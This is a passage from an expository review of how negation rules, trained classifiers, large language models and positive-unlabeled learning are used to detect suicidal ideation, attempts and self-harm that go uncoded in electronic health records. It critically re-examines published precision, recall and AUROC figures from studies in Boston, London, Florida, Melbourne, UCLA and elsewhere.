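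Three terms, "no", "without" and "no evidence of", accounted for 82% of the negations NegEx identified correctly. The word "not" was much less reliable, and NegEx was right only 58% of the time when it relied on it. "This is not an infection" rules out an infection, but "This is not the source of the infection" implies that there is one.

*ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended the method to time and person. It assumes that each mention is affirmed, recent and about the patient unless a trigger word changes this. "History" makes a mention historical, "if" makes it hypothetical, and "mother" or "father" assigns it to someone else. A trigger's effect lasts until the end of the sentence, unless a word such as "but" or "presents" ends it sooner. In "Mother attempted suicide and patient presents with low mood", ConText therefore assigns the attempt to the mother and the low mood to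 the patient. Other triggers come after the term, and *ContextD*, which adapts the method to Dutch, gives "ruled out" as an example.

Chapman and colleagues tested ConText on 1,620 mentions of medical conditions in 90 emergency department reports, all for patients with respiratory diagnoses. They judged its output against a physician's labels.

| What ConText had to recognise | Precision | Recall |
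|---|---|---|
| Negated | 97% | 97% |
| Hypothetical | 94% | 83% |
| Historical | 74% | 67% |
| About someone else | 100% | 50% |

The last row is nearly meaningless, because only eight mentions were about someone else and ConText found four of them. ConText's negation results are much better than NegEx's, but its test was easier because it covered only 55 conditions and the software had already sorted out some negations before ConText ran.

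The weak results for historical mentions matter more for suicide. Chapman and colleagues counted a condition as historical if it had begun at least 14 days before the visit, but clinicians also use "history" for problems that began only a few days earlier. Sometimes nothing in the sentence marks the event as past. A system that relies on these rules to separate new suicide attempts from old ones will probably get many wrong.

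Many hospitals run such rules inside a larger program. Zhong and colleagues used cTAKES, a free toolkit that matches words in clinical notes to standard medical concepts and labels each mention. One module uses NegEx to detect negation, a second marks whether the event comes before, during or after the time of writing, and a third marks whether the mention is about the patient or someone else.

The Boston notes often recorded the absence of suicidal behaviour in the style of a form, as in "suicidal behavior: none". The negation module did not recognise this format and labelled many such entries as affirmed. The list that Chapman and colleagues published in 2001 helps explain why. It omits "none" and includes "denied" only as a phrase that comes before a term, but in "suicidal behavior: denied" it comes after. Removing the punctuation also removes the colon, which shows a human reader how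 the two halves are related. If another heading follows on the same line, the rule could attach "denied" to that heading instead.

NegEx was built for dictated sentences in intensive-care summaries, where physicians seldom write this way. The problem is simple to fix once someone notices the pattern. Apache cTAKES's *Negated / Negation* lists a replacement module that covers longer distances and lets users add their own triggers before and after a term. Apache cTAKES's *YTEX Overview* describes another that recognises section headings, which should help with form text. But someone has to do this work at each hospital, because the forms differ. Developers also have few shared notes to test on because, as *Negation’s Not Solved* points out, patient privacy limits what hospitals can publish.

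Such rules are old but still widely used. *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* found no clear evidence that statistical methods label context in clinical text better than ConText.

### Early systems in New York and London

Haerian, Salmasian and Friedman published an early test of context-aware text search for suicide in 2012, using the records of child and adult inpatients at Columbia University in New York. As Zhong and colleagues summarise it, the software looked for suicide-related concepts and dropped negated mentions and family history. It found 4,087 potential cases, while diagnosis codes found 469, and only 260 patients were on both lists. Precision was similar, at 60% for text and 55% for codes. Combining the two methods raised it to 97%, according to Fernandes and colleagues.

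These figures give a rough estimate of how many patients found only by the text search were true cases. If 60% of the 4,087 patients were true cases, that is about 2,450 people. If the 97% refers to the 260 patients on both lists, about 250 of the true cases were on both. That leaves about 2,200 true cases among the 3,827 patients without a code, or about 57%.

The same calculation leaves only about six true cases among the 209 patients who had a code but no match in the text, which is hard to believe. The rates behind it came from a few hundred charts, and the 57% is probably accurate to within ten or twenty points at best. The software's concept list also focused mainly on one kind of suicide attempt, so other hospitals could not simply copy it.

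The London classifiers of 2018 worked on mental health records, where suicidal thoughts and attempts are much more common. Fernandes and colleagues used their two-word rule for ideation, with lists of negating words to exclude denials. For attempts, they combined a trained classifier with the filter for headings and questions. They tested each classifier on 500 mentions that psychiatrists and researchers had labelled by hand.

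| | Ideation rule | Attempt classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions tested | 500 | 500 |
| True cases among them | 302 | 388 |
| Flagged | 289 | 460 |
| Flagged correctly | 265 | 381 |
| Precision | 92% | 83% |
| Recall | 88% | 98% |
| Precision if every mention had been flagged | 60% | 78% |

Compared with the last row, the ideation rule raised precision from 60% to 92%. The attempt classifier raised it only from 78% to 83%, because it accepted 79 of the 112 mentions that were not true attempts. Its precision was fairly high mainly because most mentions of an attempt in these records were genuine. It would probably be much lower in a general hospital, where a larger share of mentions would be form text or denials. Fernandes and colleagues advise against using the tools elsewhere without modification.

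The 88% recall in the ideation test applies only to sentences that use the phrase the rule searches for, because every mention in the test contained that phrase. Patients whose clinicians described suicidal thoughts in other words were not in the test.

These results are also for single mentions, whereas a hospital usually wants to know about patients. The ideation rule wrongly accepted 24 of the 198 mentions that were not true (12%). If a patient who has never had suicidal thoughts says so at ten appointments, and the errors are independent, the rule has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.88^10) of misreading at least one denial. In practice the errors are not independent, because a clinic that uses the same wording every time will get the same result every time. But a system that flags anyone with at least one positive mention will still tend to flag patients with long records, and more frequent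 suicide screening makes this worse.

### The Boston pregnancy study

Zhong and colleagues ran a more useful test for uncoded patients, because they read charts from every group their software created, including the patients it had rejected. They began with 275,843 women who had a pregnancy-related code at Partners HealthCare hospitals between 1996 and 2016. Of these, 196 had a code for suicidal behaviour during pregnancy or in the 42 days after it ended, and 273,410 had no code for suicidal behaviour at any time.

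Processing the notes of all the uncoded women would have taken too long, so the team drew a sample of 5,880, or 30 for each of the 196 women who had a code. They matched the sample to the coded women on age, race and how much health care their records showed. Removing the health system's own employees left 5,282 women.

A keyword search found 1,120 women (21%) with at least one relevant term in their notes from the same period. The team then ran cTAKES on these notes. A mention counted only if it was affirmed, current and about the patient. Because cTAKES makes mistakes, the team required at least a quarter of a woman's suicide-related mentions to count, rather than just one, before flagging her. They chose that threshold by trial to cut false flags without losing many cases, and 486 women met it.

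One of the researchers then read a random sample of charts from each group. The estimated cases in the last column are the share confirmed in the sample multiplied by the size of the group.

| Group | Women | Charts read | Confirmed | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code, keyword, passed the rules | 486 | 100 | 30 | 146 |
| No code, keyword, failed the rules | 634 | 100 | 1 | 6 |
| No code, no keyword | 4,162 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
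| Code for suicidal behaviour | 196 | 50 | 38 | 149 |

The study does not report the precision of the keyword search on its own, but it can be calculated from the table. The 1,120 women with a keyword included about 146 + 6 = 152 true cases, so the precision was about 14% (152 / 1,120). A reviewer who opened every chart with a matching word would find a true case in about one chart in seven, compared with about one in three after the context rules. The rules removed 57% of the charts but only about 4% of the cases.

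That is a good trade, though 30% precision is still low. More than two thirds of the flagged women had no suicidal behaviour on chart review, mostly because of errors in the context labels, especially missed negations. A module that recognised "suicidal behavior: none" as a negation would probably have raised the precision a lot.

The estimates are uncertain because each depends on 100 charts or fewer. A result of 30 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 21% to 40%, and one in 100 with a rate of up to about 5%. At that upper limit, the rules would have rejected around 34 true cases instead of six. Given these ranges, the precision of keywords alone could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 20%. The largest unknown is the group with no keyword, which could contain up to about 125 cases. If it contained that many, the system found only about half of all cases.

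There was also only one reader, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. At Vanderbilt, two reviewers who applied the same definition disagreed often enough that a clinician had to settle the conflicts.

Codes were much more precise than the text search, with 76% of the reviewed charts confirmed compared with 30%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the text search covered only women without a code. A code is itself evidence that a clinician found something, so cases are rarer among women without one, which lowers the text search's precision.

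The two methods also found women in different situations. Of the women with codes, 69% had visited an emergency department when the suicidal behaviour was recorded, compared with 17% of those the text search flagged. The women with codes also had more psychiatric diagnoses. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the codes picked up more severe cases, and that text search may be better for finding women at risk earlier. That may be right, but 70% of the women in the text group had no suicidal behaviour, so false flags must explain some of the difference.

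Zhong and colleagues also write that using codes alone would have missed nearly half of the confirmed cases. Their calculation includes every woman who had a code during the study period but only a sample of about 2% of the women without one. Codes must miss a much larger share of cases in the full population, because the other 98% also include cases.

Scaling up from the sample would almost certainly overestimate the number of cases among all 273,410 uncoded women. In the sample, 486 of 5,282 women had a flag, and the same rate among all uncoded women would give about 25,000 flags, with perhaps 7,500 true cases. But the sample was matched to women with codes for suicidal behaviour, who were young and had their own pattern of health care use. The flagged women were 26 on average, while the women in a broader comparison group were about 36. Suicidal behaviour is more common at younger ages,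 so the sample almost certainly had more cases than a random one would.

In *Use of natural language processing in electronic medical records*, the same group (Zhong, Mittal and colleagues, 2019) screened the notes of the whole population and flagged 9,145 women, far fewer than the scaled-up figure of 25,000. Changes in the screening method may explain some of the gap. A trained classifier then cut the list of women with a flag or a code to 1,423 likely cases.

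## Trained classifiers and language models that read notes

A keyword system uses rules written by people, a trained classifier learns its rules from notes already labeled "case" or "non-case", and a large language model follows instructions written in ordinary English. Classifiers and language models can both use much more of a note than the few words around "suicid*", which helps because the keyword alone means little in most records. *Identifying suicide documentation in clinical notes through zero-shot learning* (Workman, Goulet and colleagues, 2023) reports that, of 1,000 randomly chosen veterans' notes containing "suicide" or "suicidal", fewer than 2% documented that the patient had actually thought about or attempted suicide.

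### How a classifier learns

The simplest classifiers give every word a weight and add up the weights of the words in a note. Logistic regression, a common example, turns the total into a probability:

probability of a case = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is the number of times a word appears in the note, each w is that word's weight, and b is a starting value, which is low when cases are rare. In training, the software compares its probability for each note with the note's label, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats until the errors stop falling. If training ends with b = −4 and weights of 3 for "suicidal" and 2.5 for "attempt", a note with neither word gets a probability of about 2%, and a note that contains each word once gets 82%.

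Trained classifiers don't need a list of words chosen in advance. One of Bunnell and colleagues' Florida models was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its five most useful word stems included "ba", "baker" and "act". These probably come from the Baker Act, a Florida law that allows emergency detention for a psychiatric examination. A keyword list written in another state would be unlikely to include them.

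Counting words ignores their order, so "denies chest pain, feels suicidal" looks almost the same as "denies feeling suicidal, has chest pain". A convolutional neural network (CNN) looks at short runs of words instead. The Florida version turned each word into a list of 200 numbers, passed over the text in windows of three, four and five words, and kept the strongest match for each pattern it had learned. It can learn "denies suicidal thoughts" as a unit, but in a long list of denied symptoms, "denies" may be too far from "suicidal" to fit in the same window. A negation rule with a five-word limit has much the same problem. Transformers, the design behind RoBERTa and today's large language models, relate each word to the other words in a passage, so distance matters much less.

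### Where the labels come from

Human readers give the best labels, but they are slow. Rozova and colleagues estimate that labelling and checking took up to 20 person-hours per 1,000 triage notes, even though these notes are very short. Their two hospitals supplied more than a million notes, so the job may have taken around 21,000 hours, or over ten years of full-time work for one person.

Readers also need training before their labels are reliable. In *Natural language processing to identify suicidal ideation and anhedonia*, Vance, Way and colleagues (2025), of the health data company Holmusk, had eight mental health clinicians label the same 94 sentences from the notes of patients with depression. Agreement was 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like Cohen's kappa but works for any number of readers. The clinicians discussed their disagreements, the team made the instructions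 more detailed, and agreement on a new set of 78 sentences rose to 0.80. Some of that gain may have come from the new sentences being easier to label.

The classifier that Vance and colleagues trained on these clinicians' labels had a precision of 95% for ideation with intent or a plan, and 87% for ideation without either. People also find vaguer suicidal thoughts harder to label. The team had used a keyword search to select text with many relevant mentions, so both figures would be lower on ordinary notes.

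More labelled notes usually improve a classifier. Kormilitzin and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a medium-sized transformer, to find self-harm in Oxford mental health notes. With 542 labelled notes, it had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. With 1,084, precision rose to 0.94 and recall to 0.81.

In weak supervision, a program does most of the labeling that people would otherwise do, and it makes some errors. Cusick, Adekkanattu and colleagues (2021), in *Using weak supervision and deep learning to classify clinical notes*, used keyword and negation rules to label 17,978 notes from 600 patients at risk of suicidal ideation. They trained several classifiers on these labels and tested them on 837 notes that people had read. A convolutional neural network did best, with an F1-score of 0.82 for current ideation. The F1-score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), and it is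 high only when both are high.

A classifier trained on notes labeled by a rule can improve on that rule if the rule's mistakes are scattered, because correct labels on similar notes outweigh the wrong ones and the classifier can also pick up useful words that the rule ignores. But it will learn the rule's consistent mistakes. If the rule always marks "suicidal behavior: none" as a positive finding, the classifier will do the same, and only a test set read by people will reveal the error.

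Cusick and colleagues also ran their CNN on 5,000 randomly selected notes. It flagged 23, and reviewers agreed with 20 (87%). That precision is good for such a rare finding, but with only 23 flagged notes the true figure could be from about 66% to 97%. Reviewers did not check the other 4,977 notes, so the number of missed cases is unknown. The CNN also found nine patients with documented ideation and no code for it.

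### Learning from codes when the codes are missing

Diagnosis codes are the easiest labels to get, because hospitals already have them. In *Identifying and Predicting Intentional Self-Harm in Electronic Health Record Clinical Notes*, Obeid, Dahne and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers in South Carolina on 835 patients with a self-harm code and 1,670 matched patients without one. Bunnell and colleagues repeated the method in Florida.

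Training a classifier on diagnosis codes is circular if the aim is to find uncoded patients. Every uncoded patient who has self-harmed goes into the training data as an example of someone who has not. The classifier also learns what coded cases look like, and these are unusual. In the Boston pregnancy study, for example, they came mostly from emergency departments. The classifier will probably be best at finding the patients whom a search by code would find anyway.

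Bunnell and colleagues checked their labels by having two medical students, who did not know which patients had codes, read the notes of 400 patients:

| | Patients read | Attempt or self-harm in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| With a code | 200 | 161 |
| Without a code | 200 | 2 |

The codes thus had a precision of 80%. Their recall in the study was 99%, since 161 of the 163 true cases had a code, but it was this high only because half of the sample was coded. In a hospital with 100 uncoded patients for each coded one, codes would find fewer than half of all cases if 1% of the uncoded patients were true cases. That 1% rate comes from only two cases in 200 uncoded patients, so the actual rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

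The CNN repeated most of the codes' errors, flagging 34 of the 39 patients whose code the reviewers did not confirm. Some of these patients may have had suicidal thoughts without an attempt, which the reviewers did not count as a case, but their notes would look similar to those of confirmed cases. Bunnell and colleagues report that the CNN had a precision of 93% to 94% against the reviewers' labels. This seems inconsistent with their own counts, because 34 false flags and at most 163 correct ones would give a precision of no more than 83%.

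Workman and colleagues tried to get around the shortage of labels in veterans' records with what they call zero-shot learning, which usually means asking a model to recognise a category for which it has seen no labelled examples. They still used codes, however, training a neural network on 20,000 notes that had both a self-harm code and the letters "suicid", and 20,000 with unrelated codes. They gave the network each note's scores on 163 words typical of the coded notes, and on words that tend to appear near those words, instead of the full text.

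None of the 163 words contained "suicid", because questionnaires had made that string common in both sets. The most prominent words included "flag", "coordinator" and "spc" (suicide prevention coordinator), which describe what the VHA does once staff have recognised that a veteran is at risk. Patients whose risk nobody acted on will have fewer of these words in their notes, and they are the most important ones to find in a search for uncoded patients.

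Two psychologists then read 100 notes with a self-harm code and 100 without. The network's AUROC on these notes was 0.946, but most of that came from separating coded notes from uncoded ones, which the codes could already do. The reported rates imply that only two of the 100 uncoded notes documented suicidal thoughts or an attempt. At a threshold of 0.5, the network flagged four of these uncoded notes, one of them correctly.

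Workman and colleagues also had the psychologists read the 16 uncoded notes that contained "suicid" and had a probability of 0.90 or more. Seven documented suicidal thoughts or an attempt, a precision of 44%, though with so few notes the true figure could be from about 20% to 70%. They reported a precision of 94% because they also counted notes that mentioned only a risk factor, such as depression or substance abuse.

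### Moving a classifier to another hospital

Bunnell and colleagues replicated the South Carolina method in Florida, training a new model with the same network design. They did not have the funding or regulatory permission to move the original trained model. Detection was slightly worse than in the original study, with an AUROC of 0.987 compared with 0.999 and an F1-score of 0.94 compared with 0.985.

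The method worked at two hospitals, but the test may have been easy. In the Florida detection data, patients with a code had an average of 11.6 notes from around the event, while controls had about two, so a model could separate them partly by the amount of text. Words such as "baker", from Florida's Baker Act on involuntary psychiatric examination, would also be of little use in South Carolina. A hospital adopting this method would probably need to train its own model and have people read a sample of its own charts.

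Rozova and colleagues trained a model on notes from 2012 to 2017 at the Royal Melbourne Hospital, fixed its threshold, and ran it unchanged on later notes from that hospital and on ten years of notes from a regional hospital. The area under the precision-recall curve stayed at 0.84 over the next four years at the Royal Melbourne but fell to 0.78 at the regional hospital. Staff there described self-harm in different words, and the kinds of self-harm that brought people in were also different. The component that corrected spelling and abbreviations worked equally well at both hospitals, so it does not explain the drop.

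The Melbourne model is fairly simple. It applies gradient boosting to 1,931 words and phrases, adding up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. A transformer would probably handle new wording better, but the mix of patients would still differ.

### Prompting a large language model

A large language model has already learned to read from a huge amount of text, so a hospital can simply tell it what to look for. The instructions are called a prompt. Saha and Edgcomb (2026), in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, set out how to write one:

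1. Decide exactly what counts as a case, and write it down.
2. Put this into a short instruction and try it on practice notes whose answers are known.
3. Read the mistakes and change the instruction a little at a time. Early mistakes tend to involve denials and past events, so the instruction needs to spell out how to treat them.
4. Make the model answer in a fixed format, such as a single score, so that a program can read the result.
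5. Freeze the prompt and test it on notes that played no part in writing it.

They also set the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero so that the same note gets the same answer each time. The model runs on the institution's own computers, so patients' notes aren't sent to an outside company.

Their example is detecting suicidal ideation, suicide attempts and self-injury in children's emergency notes. The model gives each note a score from −3 (strong evidence against) to +3 (strong evidence for). Saha and Edgcomb used the practice notes to choose a cutoff of −1, so the system flags even some notes that the model scored as slightly negative. That suits a task in which missing a child is worse than reading an extra note.

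All the notes were synthetic. GPT-4o wrote the practice notes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the 200 test notes, half of them cases. On the test notes, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), reached 98% precision and 97% recall. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion, reached 99% recall but only 59% precision, and flagging every note would have given 50%. Real notes are messier, so these figures mainly show that the pipeline works and that the choice of model matters a great deal.

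Llama 3.3 missed three cases. Two of the notes described young people who injured themselves to cope with distress and said they were not trying to die. The prompt instructed the model to count self-injury even when the patient denied suicidal intent, but it scored these notes as negative. Saha and Edgcomb think it gave the denial more weight than the documented behaviour. The third note described a grieving child who wished to die to be with a pet, and the model seems to have treated this as ordinary grief.

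When asked for a plain yes or no, the language model identified all 100 cases but also wrongly flagged six notes that described distress without any suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Asking separately about thoughts, behaviour and intent would probably also help, since a patient who denies intent may still have injured themselves.

Denials like these are common in real records. Workman and colleagues mention a veteran who came to hospital reporting a suicide attempt and whose note, hours later, recorded a denial of suicidal ideation. A system that treated the latest denial as decisive would miss this patient.

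Kormilitzin and colleagues compared prompting a model with training one on real notes. They prompted Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google, which ran inside the health service's own secure system on a single modest graphics processor. For the presence of self-harm, Gemma's precision and recall were both 0.92, while RoBERTa, trained on all 1,084 notes, had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.81.

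RoBERTa and Gemma differed most on the timing of self-harm when examples were rare. RoBERTa found none of the notes in which the time was unknown. Gemma found 44% of them, though only about a third of its flags in that group were right. When the researchers asked only whether a note recorded self-harm in the last 90 days, RoBERTa did slightly better, with an F1-score of 0.81 to Gemma's 0.74. The confidence intervals overlap because the test set had only 51 notes recording self-harm in that period.

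A trained classifier is therefore still a sensible choice when there is one well-defined question and a few hundred labelled examples of each answer. Prompting a language model does better when some categories are rare, but it needs labelled notes too. Kormilitzin and colleagues used 542 notes to develop their prompt and another 542 to check it before the final test.

Gemma's mistakes resemble those of the older systems. It mistook standard wording in risk-assessment forms for an actual event, overlooked brief mentions of self-harm in long histories, and treated "a few weeks ago" as more than 90 days ago. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and Gemma 3 from early 2025, and much stronger models have come out since, including some that hospitals can download. The newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but nobody has run them on these notes.

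### Children's emergency visits at UCLA

The most detailed comparison of codes, other coded data and notes comes from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* (Edgcomb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,828 mental health emergency visits, one per child, by patients aged 6 to 17 between October 2017 and October 2019. Two trained annotators read all 28,861 notes and agreed with a kappa of 0.93, and child psychiatrists settled the disagreements.

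They judged that 1,760 visits (46%) involved suicidal ideation, a suicide attempt, preparation for one or non-suicidal self-injury. Only 1,282 visits had a diagnosis code for suicide or self-injury. Even if all those codes were correct, 27% of the true cases had none.

The team set aside 724 visits for developing the text methods and used the other 3,104 to train and test ten random forests, each given different information. They refined a prompt using a 1-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.2, with advice from a community board, and then had Llama 3.3 score every note from −3 to +3. Each visit received the highest score among its notes. The main alternative text method compared each sentence with the most similar sentences that annotators had labelled.

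| Information given to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm codes, plus chief concern | 0.865 |
| The same, plus answers to a suicide screening form | 0.935 |
| All structured data | 0.965 |
| Notes only, scored by Llama 3.3 | 0.962 |
| Notes only, compared with labelled sentences | 0.970 |
| All structured data, plus Llama 3.3 scores | 0.977 |

A classifier using codes and chief concern ranked a randomly chosen case below a randomly chosen non-case about one time in seven, compared with about one time in 43 for a classifier using all the inputs.

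Most of the improvement did not require reading notes. Adding the screening answers closed more than half of the gap, and the full set of structured data closed most of the rest. A hospital without the computers to run a language model could therefore still do much better than with codes alone. But the full set includes information available only at the end of a visit, such as whether the child went on to a psychiatric ward. That information can help count past visits, but it can't be used to alert staff during a visit.

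Precision can be estimated roughly by assuming that the scores of cases and non-cases follow bell curves of equal width. At the cutoff where recall and specificity are equal, both would be about 92% for the best system (AUROC 0.977) and 78% for codes and chief concern (AUROC 0.865). Precision would then be about 91% and 75% at this study's prevalence of 46%, but about 38% and 16% if only 5% of visits were cases. The lower prevalence is closer to what a general emergency department would see, because the study included only children whose visit had some sign of a mental health problem.

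### Which children the codes miss

Codes and chief concern worked less well for boys (AUROC 0.817) than for girls (0.902), and less well for children aged 6 to 12 (0.821) than for adolescents (0.880). The age difference came from the boys, whose AUROC was 0.753 at ages 6 to 12 and 0.847 in adolescence. The figure for girls was almost the same at both ages.

| Group | Codes and chief concern | All structured data plus Llama 3.3 |
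|---|---|---|
| Depressive disorders | 0.896 | 0.963 |
| Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder | 0.809 | 0.956 |
| Autism | 0.736 | 0.936 |
| Psychotic disorders | 0.718 | 0.867 |
| Disruptive and conduct disorders | 0.703 | 0.858 |
| Intellectual disability | 0.568 | 0.933 |
| Hispanic boys aged 6 to 12 | 0.684 | 0.965 |
| Black boys aged 6 to 12 | 0.754 | 0.959 |

Codes and chief concern were hardly better than chance for children with an intellectual disability, though only 66 children in the whole study had that diagnosis and the estimate is very uncertain (0.41 to 0.73). Edgcomb and colleagues suggest that these children often arrive with aggression or other disruptive behaviour and do not immediately say they feel suicidal. Staff may then code the visit as, for example, a behavioural problem in autism and leave out the suicidal thoughts.

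If codes miss more boys than girls, they could distort public statistics. Studies of emergency visits attribute the rise in suicidality among young people mainly to adolescent girls, and part of that difference between girls and boys would then come from the coding. The annotators found suicidal thoughts or self-injury at 45% of visits by younger children and 46% of those by adolescents.

Adding the notes narrowed these gaps, reducing the difference between the best and worst demographic groups from 0.285 to 0.100. Scores for children with psychotic or disruptive disorders stayed below 0.90, so a single cutoff would still work less well for them. Hospitals would need to check the results for each group before relying on such a system, which is hard when groups are small.

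### Passing uncertain notes to a second reader

Language models read notes slowly. Llama 3.3 took about 25 minutes to read Saha and Edgcomb's synthetic children's notes on a powerful desktop computer. At several seconds per note, the same machine would need centuries to read the 2 billion free-text records of 30 million patients in BIFAP, a Spanish research database. In *Validating LLM-Based extraction of clinical events*, Martínez-Alcalá, Peñaranda-Navazo and colleagues therefore use a cascade, in which a fast model reads first and passes on only what it is unsure about.

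More than 70 search patterns first pick out records that might concern suicide. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, then sorts each one into death by suicide, suicide attempt, suicidal ideation or unrelated, and gives a confidence score. If the score is below a set threshold, the record goes to a person or to Qwen-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Alibaba. Both models were trained further on 5,040 texts that a larger Qwen-2.5 had labelled and experts had checked. People who check a suggested label may be inclined to accept it, so some of the larger model's errors could have survived. Qwen-2.5 also dates from 2024 and has stronger successors.

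Preliminary F1-scores were 0.968 for death by suicide and 0.931 for ideation. An F1-score of 0.931 could mean 93% precision and 93% recall, or 88% precision and 99% recall, a large difference for anyone reading the flags. The scores apply only to records that matched one of the search patterns.

The cascade passed 9% of records on for human review, and the "unrelated" category caused the most uncertainty. Martínez-Alcalá and colleagues say that people cannot review that share of records at BIFAP's scale, and they suggest using another language model to check the uncertain cases. If the search patterns kept 1% of the 2 billion records, 9% of those would be 1.8 million texts. Reading them at the Melbourne rate of 20 hours per 1,000 notes would take 36,000 hours.

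Passing uncertain records to a second model helps only if that model is right where the first is unsure. The overall F1-score can't show this because it mostly reflects the other 91% of records. Such a cascade also doesn't catch the first model's confident mistakes. In the synthetic notes, Llama 3.3 gave the self-injury cases it missed a score of −2 or −3, so a system that passed on only scores near zero would not have sent them to a second reader.

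## Estimating uncoded self-harm from coded data

Software can also look for patients with uncoded self-harm using only coded data, which is all that some research databases contain. These data hold indirect evidence of self-harm, such as injuries with no recorded intent and psychiatric diagnoses. But a classifier trained on codes has the same problem here as in South Carolina and Florida, because it treats every uncoded case as a non-case. Positive-unlabeled learning methods don't make this assumption. A team led from the University of New Mexico used one of them to estimate how many US veterans have a history of self-harm that was never coded.

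### What an ordinary classifier learns from codes

A classifier trained to separate coded from uncoded patients estimates the probability that a patient has a code. Researchers want the probability that the patient has self-harmed. If codes are never wrong, the two are related like this:

g = p × c

Here g is the probability that a patient with certain characteristics has a self-harm code, p is the probability that such a patient has ever self-harmed, and c is the probability that such a patient has a code if they have self-harmed. If c is 0.25 for all patients, g is only 0.25 even for someone who has certainly self-harmed, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag nobody.

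This is easy to repair if c is the same for everyone. Dividing each score by c gives p, and the ranking of patients was right all along, because dividing by a constant doesn't change the order. For patients already known to have no code, *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) gives the probability of a hidden case:

P(case, given no code) = g(1 − c) / (c(1 − g))

If a classifier gives an uncoded record a 10% chance of having a self-harm code (g = 0.10), and only a quarter of true cases are coded (c = 0.25), the chance that the patient is an uncoded case is about one in three.

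If c differs between patients, the same score can mean very different things:

| Score (g) | Chance that a case has a code (c) | Chance that an uncoded patient is a case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50% | 11% |
| 0.10 | 25% | 33% |
| 0.10 | 12.5% | 78% |

Now the ranking is wrong too, because patients whose self-harm is least likely to be coded end up too low on the list, and they matter most in a search for uncoded cases. *The Label Is Not the Disease* deals with a disease that a laboratory test can confirm, so researchers can measure c. No test shows whether someone has ever self-harmed, so researchers must either read charts or make an assumption about c.

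The New Mexico team began in 2020 with an ordinary classifier that looked at visits instead of patients. It was trained with every visit that had no self-harm code labelled as a non-case, as described in *Using Machine Learning Imputed Outcomes to Assess Drug-Dependent Risk of Self-Harm* (Nestsiarovich, Kumar and colleagues, 2021). The team applied it to more than 10 million insured patients with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder, bipolar disorder or major depression. The number of visits given a probability above 0.5 was 10.1 times the number with a self-harm code. The sum of all the probabilities was 19 times the number of coded events, so the team concluded that codes record only one event in 19.

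That conclusion is doubtful. A classifier trained only to reproduce the codes should give probabilities that add up to about the number of coded events. A total 19 times higher probably depends on how the team weighted or sampled the visits in training, although they also checked the model against clinicians' judgments. Nestsiarovich and colleagues used the method for a less demanding purpose, comparing drug treatments for bipolar disorder. When they varied the probability threshold for counting an event from 0.2 to 0.95, the direction of the associations between drugs and self-harm did not change.

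### Assuming that coded cases are a random sample

Positive-unlabeled learning starts with a group of known cases and a mixed group of hidden cases and non-cases. It aims to estimate the share of hidden cases in the mixed group (α), and then how likely each patient is to be a hidden case.

Most of these methods assume that cases are "selected completely at random", meaning that every case has the same chance of getting a code, whatever the patient's characteristics. Coded cases would then be a random sample of all cases. According to *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), the assumption is popular because it lets researchers use ordinary classifiers with only minor changes. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) still describes it as standard.

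Kumar and Lambert (2024), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, turn the assumption into an estimate of α with an algorithm called PULSCAR. An ordinary classifier first scores every patient. If hidden cases resemble coded ones, their scores should have the same distribution. The scores of uncoded patients are then a mixture:

uncoded scores = α × (coded-case scores) + (1 − α) × (non-case scores)

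The share of non-cases can't be negative, so the hidden cases can never outnumber the uncoded patients at any score. This puts a ceiling on α. Here is a made-up example:

| Score | Coded patients | Uncoded patients | Ceiling on α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 85% | none |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 40% |
| High | 60% | 3% | 5% |

If 6% of uncoded patients were hidden cases and 60% of those had high scores, 3.6% of all uncoded patients would have high scores. Only 3% do, so α can't be more than 5%. PULSCAR does the same calculation with smooth curves instead of three bands and reports roughly the maximum possible α. The true α is lower if some high scorers are non-cases, so the estimate is good only if some range of scores contains almost no non-cases.

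The assumption that coded cases are a random sample of all cases is almost certainly false for self-harm, because severe episodes are more likely to bring a patient to hospital and to receive a code. Kumar, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *PULSNAR* that their earlier algorithm, which relied on this assumption, did worse when coded cases were not representative.

The error can be large. Kumar and Lambert describe cases of two subtypes, A and B, which could occur in a 30:70 ratio among coded cases but 80:20 among hidden ones. Suppose hidden cases are 10% of uncoded patients (8% subtype A, 2% subtype B) and the scores separate the subtypes perfectly. Subtype B makes up 70% of coded cases but only 2% of uncoded patients, so the estimate cannot exceed 2% / 0.7, or about 2.9%. The algorithm would estimate 2.9% instead of the true 10%, because clinicians usually code subtype B, leaving few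 of its cases hidden.

### How PULSNAR works

PULSNAR, which stands for "positive unlabeled learning selected not at random", replaces the assumption with a weaker one. Cases of different subtypes can have different chances of getting a code, but within a subtype the chance is the same for everyone. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It trains a classifier, a form of gradient boosting, to separate coded cases from uncoded patients, and records which features helped most.
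2. It sorts the coded cases into groups with similar features, giving more weight to the features that helped most. A statistical criterion sets the number of groups.
3. For each group, it trains a new classifier to separate those coded cases from all the uncoded patients, and uses the ceiling to estimate what share of uncoded patients are hidden cases of that subtype.
4. It adds up the shares. In the example above, 8% and 2% give the correct total of 10%.
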